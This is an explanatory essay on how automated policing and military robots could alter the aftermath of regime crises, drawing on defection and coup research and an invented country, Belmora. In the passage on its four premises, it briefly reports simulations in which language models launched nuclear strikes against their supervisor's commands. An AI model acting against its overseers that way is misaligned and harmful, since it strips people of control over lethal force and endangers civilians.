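# What automated enforcement implies for the aftermath of regime crises

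## Security forces in a regime crisis, and what it means to automate them

A regime crisis is a period when mass protest, a contested succession or a dispute over who lawfully governs puts a ruler's hold on power in real doubt. How it ends depends a good deal on the security forces, meaning the army, police, guards and intelligence services that enforce a state's orders. Machines already do some of the work of soldiers and police. If they came to do most of it, far fewer people would be able to refuse a ruler's order, and crises that used to be decided by such refusals might end differently.

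### Why a ruler depends on people who obey

A ruler who wants to clear a square of protesters depends on other people to do it. The order goes from the ruler to a minister, then to a general, and down through colonels and lieutenants to several thousand people with shields and rifles, and at each step someone has to pass it on or carry it out. In ordinary times people rarely consider refusing, because anyone who refuses expects the others to obey and arrest him. In a crisis that expectation weakens. A lieutenant who thinks the next platoon will not shoot, or that the ruler will be gone within the week, has less to fear from refusing and more to fear from having fired. Refusal can then spread quickly, because a ruler can punish refusers only while enough others are willing to carry out the punishment.

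This section uses an invented country, Belmora, to define its terms. Belmora has a president, an army of eight brigades, a national police and a presidential guard. It enters a regime crisis when the president claims victory in an election he probably lost and 300,000 people fill the capital's main square.

*Defection* is any withdrawal of obedience by security forces, from quiet refusal to joining the opposition. A police captain who falsely reports that his trucks will not start has defected, and so has a colonel who drives his tanks into the square to protect the crowd. In a *cohesive defection*, the force abandons the ruler together, under its commanders. For example, Belmora's chief of staff tells the president that the army will not fire, and all eight brigades follow the chief of staff. In a *split*, some units leave and others stay, which creates two armed sides. Three northern brigades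 might declare for the opposition while the guard and the other five brigades stand by the president.

The *aftermath* is Belmora's political situation in the years after the crisis: rule by the old president, a democracy, a military government, another autocracy or a civil war. It is distinct from the events of the crisis week. A president may flee within days, and the generals who refused to shoot for him may then rule for a decade.

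### Three degrees of automation

Automated enforcement is the use of machines to patrol, identify, detain or kill, with few or no people carrying out the order. The difference between few people and none matters. Clearing the square in Belmora requires going there, choosing whom to stop, deciding to use force on them, and using it. Machines can take over some of these steps and leave the rest to people.

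A remotely operated machine goes to the scene in its operator's place. The operator watches the crowd on a screen in a control room, chooses the target and gives the command to act. He may find an order easier to carry out because the crowd cannot hurt him or plead with him face to face, but he can still refuse it, as a rifleman could.

With a supervised machine, the software also picks out the person and may start the action, while a human either approves each step or watches and can stop it. If the machine needs approval, a frightened or doubtful supervisor who does nothing blocks the act, but if the supervisor only has a veto, doing nothing lets it go ahead. Much defection consists of people failing to act, so the choice between approval and veto could matter as much as the choice of machine.

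A machine that needs no operator also removes the operator's veto. People still decide to deploy it, and others set its limits beforehand, but no one is needed to carry out the order, so no one can refuse at that point. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study-group paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines lethal autonomous weapon systems roughly as weapons designed to identify, select and engage targets without a human operator's real-time supervision. Military writers describe degrees of autonomy by whether the human is inside the decision loop, on it or outside it.

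The *automated share* is the part of a state's usable force that needs no soldier or police officer to carry out an order. Suppose Belmora can deploy a force equivalent to 40,000 officers, and machines without operators supply the equivalent of 4,000 of them. Its automated share is one tenth. A state whose only machines are remotely piloted drones has an automated share of zero, however many it has, though the drones may reduce the number of people whose obedience the president needs.

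### Machines on the battlefield

Most of the evidence on ground robots in combat comes from Ukraine. The country contracted 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, twice the total for all of 2025, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026). Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) reports more than 100,000 frontline missions by August 20. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports more than 25,000 in August alone.

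Very few of these missions involve fighting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion devoted to ground robots, Bidochko reports that roughly 19 of every 20 tasks are supply or evacuation and that combat makes up 2 percent. She judges that the fleet "primarily absorbs labor". The machines also often break down or blow up. Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to retrieve one soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and the seventh brought him back. The rescue justified those losses, but they suggest that an army would need many machines to hold contested ground with robots alone.

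Some operations come close to replacing infantry. *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes a remote-controlled vehicle with a machine gun that reportedly held a frontline position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, but argues that drones cannot replace infantry. News Anyway reports that in May 2026 Ukrainian National Guard troops cleared a fortified Russian position near Kupiansk with drones and ground robots, without sending any soldiers onto the field. Russian drones defeated a larger attempt in the autumn, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Axe expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and a later attack might get through.

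In such reports, "zero soldiers" means that no soldiers are at the point of contact. A Ukrainian robot-company commander told News Anyway that people must stay involved in the decisions and that, with robots, coordinating systems takes fewer soldiers than it used to. So most of what Ukraine has shown so far is remote operation on a very large scale, with some automated help with aiming.

China has also moved armed robots into regular units. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* traces the spread of robot dogs since 2024 through all the main army formations of the Western Theatre Command, which covers the Himalayan frontier. It also describes a February 2026 drill on the Tibetan Plateau that combined soldiers with machines.

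Software now helps choose targets. The Belfer Center paper describes Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage for targeting. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite command programs that assign tasks to drones automatically and propose strikes to soldiers. Automation seems to be further along in selecting targets than in guarding streets.

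### Machines used on a country's own population

Police forces use their machines mainly to watch. The French Gendarmerie flies more than 650 drones, according to Shephard Media's *Eurosatory 2026*, and European agencies in general use theirs for tasks such as monitoring events, patrolling borders and managing traffic. Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* reports that San Francisco's police have 103 drones and about 70 qualified pilots. The fleet had responded to more than 4,000 incidents by August, but it still depends on a sizable group of trained people. Singapore began drone patrols in May 2026 with cameras that detect and track automatically. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Unmanned, but never without a human touch* stresses that the live video goes to a police command center, where officers make the judgments.

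In Los Angeles, police launched drones at least 31 times over a protest on January 31, 2026, and 32 times over another on March 28, according to flight records in IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests*. The drones filmed the protests, while police officers later fired tear gas at people who had ignored an order to disperse at the January protest. The same report describes a demonstration by the drones' manufacturer in which two operators controlled eight aircraft. This reduces the number of people needed to watch a crowd, but moving the crowd still takes as many officers as before.

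Chinese police robots go somewhat further. A wheeled traffic robot in Hangzhou spots e-bike riders without helmets and politely warns them, but it has no gun and no power of arrest, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). The Straits Times' *How to catch a baddie* describes a robot dog that can physically restrain someone, by firing a net at a person who raises a knife, and that its makers have trained to respond on its own to more than 200 situations. It was shown at a police-technology fair in September 2026, and thirty Chinese cities have bought it. A showcase is poor evidence of how it would perform in a hostile crowd, and the newspaper lists its uses as street patrols and public events.

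Police use of robots to kill predates all of this, but it is rare. In 2016, Dallas police became the first to kill a suspect with a robot, which they used to set off explosives during a standoff with a sniper (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Guariglia (2026) warns that people across the United States have no laws protecting them from armed police drones and robots. The Belfer Center paper also finds no global agreement on military AI.

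The closest thing to a plan for clearing a city without human forces is a study by Du Bo and colleagues at the engineering university of China's People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force responsible for internal security. *중국에서 드론·로봇개 활용한 '무인 시위진압' 시나리오 공개*, an April 2026 report in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, outlines the study's scenario, in which no police officer or soldier takes part. Rumors of a coup stir up a crowd, which gathers in a city square and attacks government offices. Drones, crewless armored vehicles and robot dogs block the roads and seize the leading agitators, an internet shutdown stops the rest from spreading information, and the crowd disperses.

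Il Giornale's *Zero contatto fisico*, an Italian account of the same study, adds that human supervisors stay off-site and set ethical limits instead of giving tactical orders, and that the arresting machines carry mainly nets and tasers. Press coverage leaves it unclear whether a remote officer would still have to approve each arrest. The setting appears to be Taipei after unification with the mainland, so the crowd belongs to a newly absorbed population. The study is a paper exercise. In practice, the machines would have to tell a violent instigator from a panicking bystander in a dense crowd, a problem Il Giornale lists as unsolved. A Beijing expert cited by Kyunghyang Shinmun also warns that hackers could attack the central AI system and its communications.

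To hold Belmora's capital without soldiers, machines would have to watch and close streets, detain and transport thousands of people, guard ministries and broadcasters, and do all this for weeks. Police routinely use machines for surveillance. Products and a published scenario exist for closing streets and making mass arrests, but there is no known case of a state doing this without officers. The automated share of any state's force today is therefore probably close to zero.

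Experience from Ukraine applies only partly to a regime crisis. An unarmed crowd has no attack drones, so a robot that would last an hour at the front might last much longer in a city. But a gun that holds a trench by firing at whatever approaches cannot run a checkpoint that nurses and other workers have to pass through. A ruler prepared to kill indiscriminately could manage with less capable machines than one who wants the city to keep working. If an army brigade joined the crowd and brought its own drones, robot losses in the capital would be like those at the front.

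### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting automation to change the aftermath of regime crises has four premises, the last of which draws on the others.

1. The aftermaths of past regime crises depended on what the security forces did.
2. Machines can do the work of those forces.
3. Machines will not refuse or split as people do.
4. So the outcomes that began with refusal or with a split disappear.

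The claim that the aftermath of a regime crisis depends on how soldiers behave can be tested against the historical record of defections. Machines can already do the security forces' hauling and surveillance, but the claim that they will be able to do most of the forces' other work is still a forecast.

The claim that machines will not refuse orders as people do predates the current machines. South China Morning Post's *Meet China’s RoboCop* (2016) reported on a Chinese security robot that would not "second-guess commands", and a human-rights observer asked whether the authorities would abuse that. Yet a machine that never spares a crowd out of conscience may still disobey orders. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Such disobedience could as easily mean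 more killing of protesters as less. But the argument depends only on machines not refusing as people do, which is a weaker claim than that they will always obey.

Even if the first three premises hold, the conclusion covers only the aftermath of crises that began within the security forces. Rulers also die, run out of money or make deals with their opponents, and automation does not rule out democracy emerging in one of those ways.

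The argument also rests on the assumption that one ruler controls all the machines. Suppose that Belmora's president is the key-holder for the guard's machines, meaning the person whose authorization they accept, while the chief of staff is the key-holder for the army's. If the two men fall out over the election, the capital has two armed sides even though every machine follows its key-holder's orders. It is unclear whether divided command could restore the split that automation seemed to abolish, and whether the result would be a civil war, a bargain between the key-holders or something without precedent among human armies.

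## What has followed when armed forces defected or split

Enough mass uprisings against autocrats have occurred since 1945 for researchers to compare what armies did with what came afterwards. The results broadly support the premise that the aftermath depends on the security forces. Whether defection leaves a country more democratic is less clear, partly because researchers define defection differently and partly because some study only successful uprisings.

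Most of this research concerns the army. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer 2018) treats soldiers as a dictator's last line of defense, because by the time tanks are in the streets, the police have already failed to contain the protests. By one count cited in the paper, nonviolent mass protest brought down only 7 percent of the autocratic leaders who lost power between 1950 and 2012, while coups by soldiers or other insiders brought down a third.

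Researchers mostly measure the aftermath with the Polity scale, which scores a country's institutions each year from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). A score of 6 is the usual threshold for calling a country a democracy.

### Four ways a crisis has ended

Rasler, Thompson and Bou Nassif's *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* quotes the political scientist Zoltan Barany, who sorted the armies of the 2011 Arab uprisings into three groups. The regime was most likely doomed where the army decided not to back it, as in Tunisia and Egypt, and survived where soldiers stood by it, as in Bahrain and Syria. Where the army divided, as in Libya and Yemen, the outcome depended on other factors such as foreign intervention, the strength of the opposition and the old regime's will to fight.

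Barany's groups cover only one part of the aftermath, whether the regime survives. Tunisia and Egypt are in the same group, but five years later Tunisia was a democracy and Egypt had a former general as president. An army that abandons a ruler can leave power to civilians or keep it, so this section distinguishes four routes.

In 1989, Czechoslovakia's army stayed in its barracks while crowds demanded an end to communist rule, and within three years the country had become a democracy.

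In February 2011 senior Egyptian officers pressed President Hosni Mubarak to resign and took power themselves. They allowed elections, but in July 2013 the army removed the winner, Mohamed Morsi. General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who led that coup, became president the following year.

In Libya, a split in the army led to civil war. Muammar Qaddafi's forces attacked protests that had begun peacefully in early 2011, and parts of the army ended up fighting on different sides.

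China's rulers survived the protests of 1989. That June, soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. There were isolated reports of soldiers fraternizing with the protesters, but no whole unit joined them.

In October 2025, after about two weeks of protests in Madagascar that began over water and power cuts, an army unit called CAPSAT sided with the demonstrators. President Andry Rajoelina, whom CAPSAT had helped bring to power in 2009, fled. Within a week of the mutiny the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, was president, and he promised elections within two years. It will be years before anyone can compare Madagascar's aftermath with the older cases.

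### How soldiers withhold obedience

Croissant and colleagues distinguish two ways an army can abandon a ruler. In a *loyalty shift*, it declines to use large-scale force against protesters and either stays in its barracks or signals support for them. In a coup, it removes the ruler and takes power, at least temporarily. In both cases, the army usually defects as a whole. If Belmora's chief of staff tells the president that the army will not fire, then lets parliament find a successor, that is a loyalty shift. If he arrests the president and announces that he will govern until order returns, it is a coup.

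Disloyalty also takes smaller forms, and the form it takes depends partly on whether the opposition uses violence. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns increase the likelihood of shirking, open criticism of the regime or support for the opposition, and withdrawal of support from the regime. Desertion and side-switching are more likely during violent campaigns. Scholars had long argued that nonviolence encourages defection in general, but the evidence was mixed. Dahl and colleagues attribute this partly to measures that grouped all these acts together.

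Their explanation is that soldiers face different consequences in unarmed and armed campaigns. A soldier facing an unarmed crowd is in little danger if he stays at his post and does nothing, but he may regret shooting for the rest of his life. A soldier fighting rebels may die if he stays, and the rebels may offer him somewhere to go and protection there.

Whether soldiers shirk or switch sides affects what comes next. If three of Belmora's eight brigades shirk, the president has five brigades left and no army against him. If the three switch sides instead, his five brigades face three, and a civil war could follow. Peaceful uprisings therefore seem to encourage the kinds of disloyalty that are least likely to create two armed sides. This is an inference, because the findings concern what soldiers do during a campaign, not what happens to the country later. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent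 and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that may help test it.

### Forty uprisings compared

To compare the routes fairly, one needs uprisings that failed as well as ones that succeeded. Croissant and colleagues started from 79 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2014 that aimed to change an autocratic regime or its leader. They kept the 40 that met with at least medium-scale repression, on the assumption that a dictator calls in the army only after other forces have tried to stop the protests. For each one they recorded the army's first response. Adding up the cases on their list gives these totals:

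| Army's first response | Uprisings | Ruler gone within one year | Transition to democracy within three years | Democracy after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 (of 5 with data) |
| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 | 5 |

The country was a democracy five years later in four out of five cases of loyalty shift, but in only about one in four cases of repression. These figures aren't adjusted for a country's wealth, its neighbors or the period. Several of the loyalty shifts happened as Soviet power in Eastern Europe collapsed, when democracy had unusually good prospects whatever soldiers did. But leaving out Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Romania and Albania hardly changes the proportion, with 9 of the remaining 11 loyalty shifts leading to democracy.

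An obedient army did not guarantee a ruler's survival. Twelve of the 19 rulers whose armies used large-scale violence lost power within a year. Other powerful people can remove a ruler whom soldiers still obey. In Poland in 1970, the army and police bloodily suppressed a shipyard workers' uprising, and the Politburo then forced out the party leader, Władysław Gomułka. In Thailand in 1992, the army fired on demonstrators, and the royal palace made the dictator step down.

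The table has no row for splits because it records only how each army first responded. Libya, Syria and Yemen all count as repression, although the armies of Libya and Yemen later divided and Syria's lost many soldiers to desertion. None of the three was a democracy five years later. Venezuela in 1958 also counts as repression, because parts of a deeply factionalized army attacked the protesters. Other soldiers mutinied, and the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez fled once he had lost the support of much of the military. Venezuela then became a democracy. A divided army can therefore also lead to democracy if the ruler gives up before the two sides settle the matter by fighting, although these cases are too few to show how often that happens.

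### When officers take power during an uprising

Coups had the worst record of the three responses in producing democracy, but that record rests on only six cases. *Revolutions and the Military* (Koehler and Albrecht 2019) covers a larger set of 77 uprisings in nondemocratic countries between 1945 and 2014. Each uprising had to involve more than 50,000 people or 3 percent of the population, draw in more than one social group, target the incumbent, and last at least a week unless the ruler resigned or violent repression ended it sooner. Officers attempted a coup in 22 of these uprisings and succeeded every time.

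Top officers led 18 of these 22 coups, which is unusual. In the 475 coup attempts that Koehler and Albrecht recorded worldwide between 1950 and 2018, 58 percent of the plotters came from outside the military leadership. Koehler and Albrecht argue that generals in an uprising usually want to save the regime by sacrificing the ruler. A general owes his rank, income and political influence to the existing system, and he has more to protect than a junior officer does. If the protesters win outright, he may lose all three, but if he removes the president first, he can keep most of what he has.

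Egypt's second coup fits this account. As early as February 2013, some senior officers were privately asking liberal opposition groups whether they would approve of removing Morsi, according to openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation*. The mass protests that gave the officers an occasion to remove him came four months later, in June.

Koehler and Albrecht compared coups during uprisings with 240 other irregular departures of autocrats, including ordinary coups, assassinations and revolutions. Major instability followed 4 of 17 coups during uprisings (24 percent) and 18 of 155 ordinary coups (12 percent). After adjusting for the type of regime, income and earlier unrest, they estimate that the risk of instability is about six times as high after a coup during an uprising as after an ordinary coup. Because instability followed only four of the coups during uprisings,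 the direction of this estimate is more reliable than its size.

The estimated risk of a drop of at least three points on the Polity scale was 2.5 times as high as after an ordinary coup, but the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. The risk did not differ reliably from that after irregular departures in general.

A second test estimated how likely an autocracy was to become a democracy within about three years. In that model, a recent mass uprising multiplies the odds of democracy by more than eight. Coups in general roughly double the odds, but a coup during an uprising has a large separate negative effect. Together, the estimates imply that such a coup reduces the odds to about a quarter of what they would be after an uprising without one.

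Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using yearly country data from 1950 to 2019, they estimated how much Polity scores changed after coups, after nonviolent campaigns for regime change, and after both together. They assumed that each event's effect halves every two years. Among nondemocracies, a campaign alone is associated with a gain of about 1.1 points in the year it happens, and a successful coup alone with a loss of about 1 point. When a campaign and a successful coup coincide, the model implies a larger gain of about 1.7 points.

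They argue that a coup exposes divisions at the top and leaves whoever is in charge reasonably afraid of another. In figures they cite, more than a third of leaders who lose power irregularly are in prison or dead within a year, compared with 2 percent of those who leave by regular means. A frightened leader who faces mass protests can seek safety by offering elections, but one who doesn't is more likely to purge his rivals and tighten his control.

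In April 1974 a movement of Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted 48 years. They wanted to end the country's colonial wars and reform relations between soldiers and civilians, but democracy was not initially a goal. Huge crowds celebrated, and many people feared that officers aligned with the Communist Party would set up a new dictatorship. Anti-communist rallies in 1975 strengthened the moderates within the army.

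Differences in method help explain why the two studies disagree. Dahl and Gleditsch count campaigns with as few as 1,000 participants, and they allow a coup and a campaign to be some years apart. They also include failed coups, which have the strongest positive results when they coincide with a campaign, whereas all 22 coups in the other study succeeded. Their positive result for successful coups depends on leaving out democracies. When they include all countries, their model implies a gain of only about 0.1 points for a successful coup during a campaign, compared with 1.1 for a campaign alone. A plausible reason is that some of these coups overthrow elected governments.

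The share of coups followed by democracy depends partly on what counts as a coup. Koehler and Albrecht list Venezuela in 1958, Burma in 1988, Romania in 1989 and Mali in 1991 as coups, while Croissant and colleagues class the army's first response in each as repression or a loyalty shift. Three of these four countries were democracies five years later. Moving all four into the coup row of the table would change its count from one democracy in five cases to four in nine.

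Both studies find that a mass uprising improves the chances of democracy, but their findings differ on what a coup adds. The answer may depend on who leads the coup. Generals who remove a president to keep everything else in place have different aims from officers who also want to remove the generals. Koehler and Albrecht expect a coup to favor democracy mainly when it targets the military leadership as well as the ruler. If Belmora's chief of staff takes power and the 300,000 people in the square go home, he will be under little pressure to hold the election he has promised.

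### The new government's first ten years

A new democracy still has to deal with the soldiers who helped create it. Rasler and colleagues studied 36 nonviolent revolts that changed the government, from Venezuela in 1958 to several cases in 2005. They rated the armed forces' disloyalty in each revolt from 0 to 5 and compared these ratings with the country's Polity score five and ten years after the revolt ended.

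After five years, countries with the largest protests had predicted scores 16 percent above the average. Greater military disloyalty went with lower scores, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. After ten years, the size of the protests no longer had a clear effect, while countries where disloyalty was highest had a predicted score of 5.1, about 20 percent below the average of 6.4. The average was just above the usual threshold for democracy, and 5.1 is just below it.

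Rasler and colleagues attribute the decline to the army's interests. Officers tend to care more about order, the defense budget and the military's standing than about wide political participation, and an army that played a large part in removing the old government can block decisions by the new one. But after long military rule, officers sometimes want to return to their barracks because governing has gone badly or is dividing them.

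These results are fragile. The uncertainty range for the lower prediction, 3.4 to 6.8, includes the average. Only 31 of the 36 countries had ten-year scores, and all five missing cases ended between 2003 and 2005, so the five-year and ten-year results describe slightly different groups of revolts. The sample was also too small to test all the possible explanations at once.

That last limitation matters because disloyalty was much more common under personalist regimes, in which one man dominates the state and often its security forces. In the ten-year data, the correlation between disloyalty and personalist rule is 0.74, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. Personalist regimes also had worse aftermaths, with predicted scores 26 percent below average. A dictator who has stripped the courts and parties of power leaves little with which to build a democracy, however the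 army behaves. Some of the harm that seems to come from defection may therefore come from the kind of regime that preceded it.

Wealth was at least as important as military disloyalty. The richest countries in the sample had predicted scores 26 percent above average after both five and ten years. Rasler and colleagues also discuss a study of the Arab uprisings by Brownlee, Masoud and Reynolds, who put most weight on strong state institutions and a varied civil society. Tunisia had labor unions, professional associations and women's organizations that could mobilize voters alongside the religious parties. In Egypt, religious institutions dominated organized life, the first elections produced a lopsided government, and secular groups were protesting against it when the army intervened. On this view, whether a general gets a second chance to take power depends heavily on what society was like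 before the crisis.

*The Dark Side of Defection* (Ashley, 2026), a study of nonviolent revolutions around the world between 1945 and 2013, also finds that defection has drawbacks. Revolutions in which security forces defected were more likely to lead to later coups and civil wars, and the governments that followed them were less democratic. Ashley argues that defectors have distinctive motives to destabilize the new order, as well as the opportunity and weapons to do so. In the imagined case of Belmora, the colonel who drove his tanks into the square to protect the crowd might expect to become defense minister. If the new government instead passes him over, cuts his budget and opens an inquiry into what his brigade did before the uprising, he has a motive to turn against it and still has the tanks.

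### What studies of successful revolutions leave out

Rasler and Ashley each compare only revolutions that succeeded, so their work does not show that a country is better off if its soldiers never defect. If defection is often the reason a revolution succeeds, these comparisons leave out most of the benefit of defection. This is a *selection problem*, in which the way researchers choose their cases distorts the relationship they want to measure.

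The distortion can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 uprisings, the security forces defect in 40 and obey in 60, and democracy never follows if the ruler stays.

| | Forces defect | Forces obey |
|---|---|---|
| Uprisings | 40 | 60 |
| Ruler falls | 36 | 12 |
| Democracy follows | 18 | 9 |
| Democracies as a share of cases where the ruler falls | 50% | 75% |
| Democracies as a share of all uprisings | 45% | 15% |

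Across all 100 uprisings, democracy is three times as common where the forces defected as where they obeyed. Defection looks harmful if a study covers only the 48 successful revolutions, because democracy followed in half of those with defection and three-quarters of those without it. Such a study leaves out the countries where the ruler stayed in power, which happened in 48 of the 60 uprisings where the forces obeyed.

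Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The first comparison applies to a country whose ruler has already fallen, and it can help a new government decide how far to trust the officers who changed sides. The second applies to a country whose uprising has just begun. It is more relevant to automation, because machines that replaced soldiers would be in place before anyone knew whether the ruler would fall. If the forces had obeyed in all 100 uprisings, and the 40 countries where they defected had then fared like the other 60, there would have been 15 democracies instead of 27.

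Dahl (2016) reports in *Military Defection* that real campaigns, like the one in the example, are much more likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces side with the protesters. Croissant and colleagues examined 40 uprisings, including failed ones. Democracy was in place five years later in 13 of the 20 cases with data where the army first responded with a loyalty shift or a coup, and in 5 of the 19 where it first responded with repression.

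Even among countries whose ruler left within a year, democracy was more common after loyalty shifts (11 of 13) than after repression (4 of 12), and least common after coups (1 of 5 with data). The cases are few, but the harm seems to come mainly from officers who take power, and less from soldiers who only refuse to shoot. This is compatible with the finding by Rasler and colleagues that the aftermath was worst where the military was most involved.

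Even with the failures included, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference defection causes. Soldiers are more willing to abandon a ruler who already seems about to fall, and some of those rulers would have fallen anyway. Defection is also more likely, according to Dahl, where a ruler has used many methods to protect himself from his own forces, so the armies that defect serve different kinds of regimes from the armies that stay loyal. In the invented example, suppose 10 of the 18 democracies that followed defection were in countries whose ruler had run out of money and would have left within months. Obedient forces would then have prevented at most 8 democracies, not the 12 implied by the simple comparison.

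The count of repression cases is biased in the other direction. Two of the five that ended in democracy, Venezuela in 1958 and Mali in 1991, are also on Koehler and Albrecht's list of coups. In both countries, soldiers attacked the protesters before officers removed the ruler. If armies had obeyed to the end in all 19 cases, fewer than five might have ended in democracy.

Defection has often made democracy possible, because many rulers would have stayed in power if their soldiers had kept shooting. It can also endanger the new democracy, since the officers who abandoned one government are armed and well placed to abandon the next. The danger seems greatest when top officers take power themselves or units change sides with their weapons, and smallest when the army stays in its barracks and lets civilians form a government.

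## How replacing soldiers could close both routes

Disobedient soldiers have opened the way to democracy in some countries and to civil war in others. Researchers have studied in some detail why soldiers disobey, and the claim that automation would close both routes depends on machines lacking those reasons.

### Why officers let a ruler fall

The political scientist Jack Paine has modeled the choice an army faces when outsiders threaten the ruler. A competent army often survives a change of regime, because the next government also needs someone to guard the borders and keep order. The army's officers can expect to keep their ranks, so they have little reason to save the ruler. A ruler who fears his own population may therefore prefer less competent soldiers who would lose everything if he fell.

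Saddam Hussein built such a force after the Gulf War, when he faced Shia and Kurdish uprisings and the United States was publicly calling for a coup. As Chin, Song and Wright recount in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (2022), he put his younger son in charge of a new Special Republican Guard and filled it with fellow Sunnis, members of loyal tribes and relatives from his home region, all of whom had good reason to fear his fall. No coup or uprising removed him, and he ruled until the American invasion of 2003.

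Some invented numbers show how the choice might look to a colonel in one of Belmora's eight brigades. He values his present life under the president at 10. If he fires on the crowd and the president falls anyway, he faces a trial, an outcome he values at 2. If he refuses and the president survives, he goes to prison, which he values at 0. If he refuses and the president falls, the new government keeps him on, which is worth 8. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the president survives. He does better by obeying when

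10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 8(1 − *p*),

which holds when *p* is above 37.5 percent. The commander of the presidential guard has worse prospects, because no new government would trust him. If he values refusing a president who then falls at 3 instead of 8, he does better by obeying whenever *p* is above about 9 percent. The colonel will abandon a president who is in serious trouble, while the guard commander will stay until the president is nearly finished.

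The colonel's estimate of *p* depends largely on what he thinks the other brigades will do. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* describes research by Gallopin, who treats loyalty as a game in which soldiers do best if they all make the same choice, whichever it is. Other studies of armies have tended to look at how a regime's institutions shape officers' interests. On Gallopin's account, two armies with identical interests could behave differently because their officers guessed differently about one another.

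Apolte (2022), in *Mass Protests, Security-Elite Defection, and Revolution*, models how top officers coordinate on whether to stay loyal. A regime can survive even intense mass protest as long as they do, yet many regimes have collapsed under protest without a coup. Apolte's case studies find that in these countries the officers had abandoned the ruler by standing aside. In the model, the protest itself can lead them to coordinate on doing so. Every general in Belmora can see a crowd of 300,000 and knows the others have seen it too. Standing aside is also easier to coordinate than a coup, because nobody has to recruit plotters or move first, and a general who has only been slow to act can still claim afterwards that he was loyal.

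The crowd also has a coordination problem. Apolte (2015, *Autocracy and the Public*) observes that the threat of revolt could restrain a dictator if each citizen were not tempted to leave the risk to others. In a threshold model, people join once enough others have joined, so revolts break out irregularly and are hard to predict. Protesters who see soldiers hesitate have more reason to come out the next day, and a bigger crowd gives the soldiers more reason to hesitate.

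### Whether a machine has the same motives

In Paine's model, the prospect of a good life under the next government matters most. A patrol robot has no rank or pension to lose, so the prospects that matter are those of the people who own, program and command it. There are far fewer of them than there are soldiers.

A soldier ordered to fire on protesters can be punished whether he obeys or refuses. The president can court-martial him for refusing, and a later government can try him for shooting. Neither threat works on a machine, but the president no longer needs his. Protesters can warn a lieutenant that he could be tried later. If drones replace him, the opposition loses one of its few means of influencing the forces in front of it.

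Soldiers may also have relatives, neighbors or fellow believers in the crowd. Rulers have long tried to weaken these ties by sending in units from another region or ethnic group. Saddam's guard, for example, was mainly Sunni, while the rebels were Shia and Kurdish. A machine has no such ties. Its designers could give it a rule against firing on unarmed people, but whoever controls the software could remove that rule.

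Refusal spreads from one unit to the next because soldiers act on guesses about what others will do. Whether a robot fires does not depend on what the robot beside it does, unless someone has designed it that way. If a fault or a built-in rule stopped one robot, every robot running the same software might stop too, which could look like a mutiny to people in the square. But the stoppage would result from the design and the situation, so a larger crowd or rumors about the president's health would not make it more likely unless the software took account of them.

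*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) draws a different conclusion from the same absence of motives. It argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term, because they depend on virtues such as loyalty, sacrifice and honor, which an algorithm can only simulate. Machines do lack loyalty, but it does not follow that they would disobey. A ruler needs loyalty from soldiers because they have other motives that pull against his orders, and he does not need it from a rifle, which has no motives. The paper's argument is stronger where it claims that autonomous agents will develop unpredictably and may break the law or act against the regime, with no punishment available to deter them.

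### How the argument developed

Roff set out an early version of this argument in 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. Most of the debate over autonomous weapons concerned war between states, but she asked what an authoritarian ruler would do with them at home. She started from selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed to explain how leaders stay in power. The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in who rules, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the leader needs. A leader stays in power by keeping this coalition satisfied. If the coalition is small, as in most dictatorships, he can give its members private rewards such as salaries, contracts and protection from prosecution. If it includes millions of voters, private rewards cost too much, and providing things like roads and schools works better.

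The soldiers and police who control a dictator's population are among the people he has to satisfy. Roff argued that autonomous weapons connected to systems for tracking people could do this work without pay, status or favors. Most of the enforcers would then drop out of the winning coalition. The dictator could also use the machines to intimidate the coalition's remaining members into supporting him, instead of rewarding them for their support.

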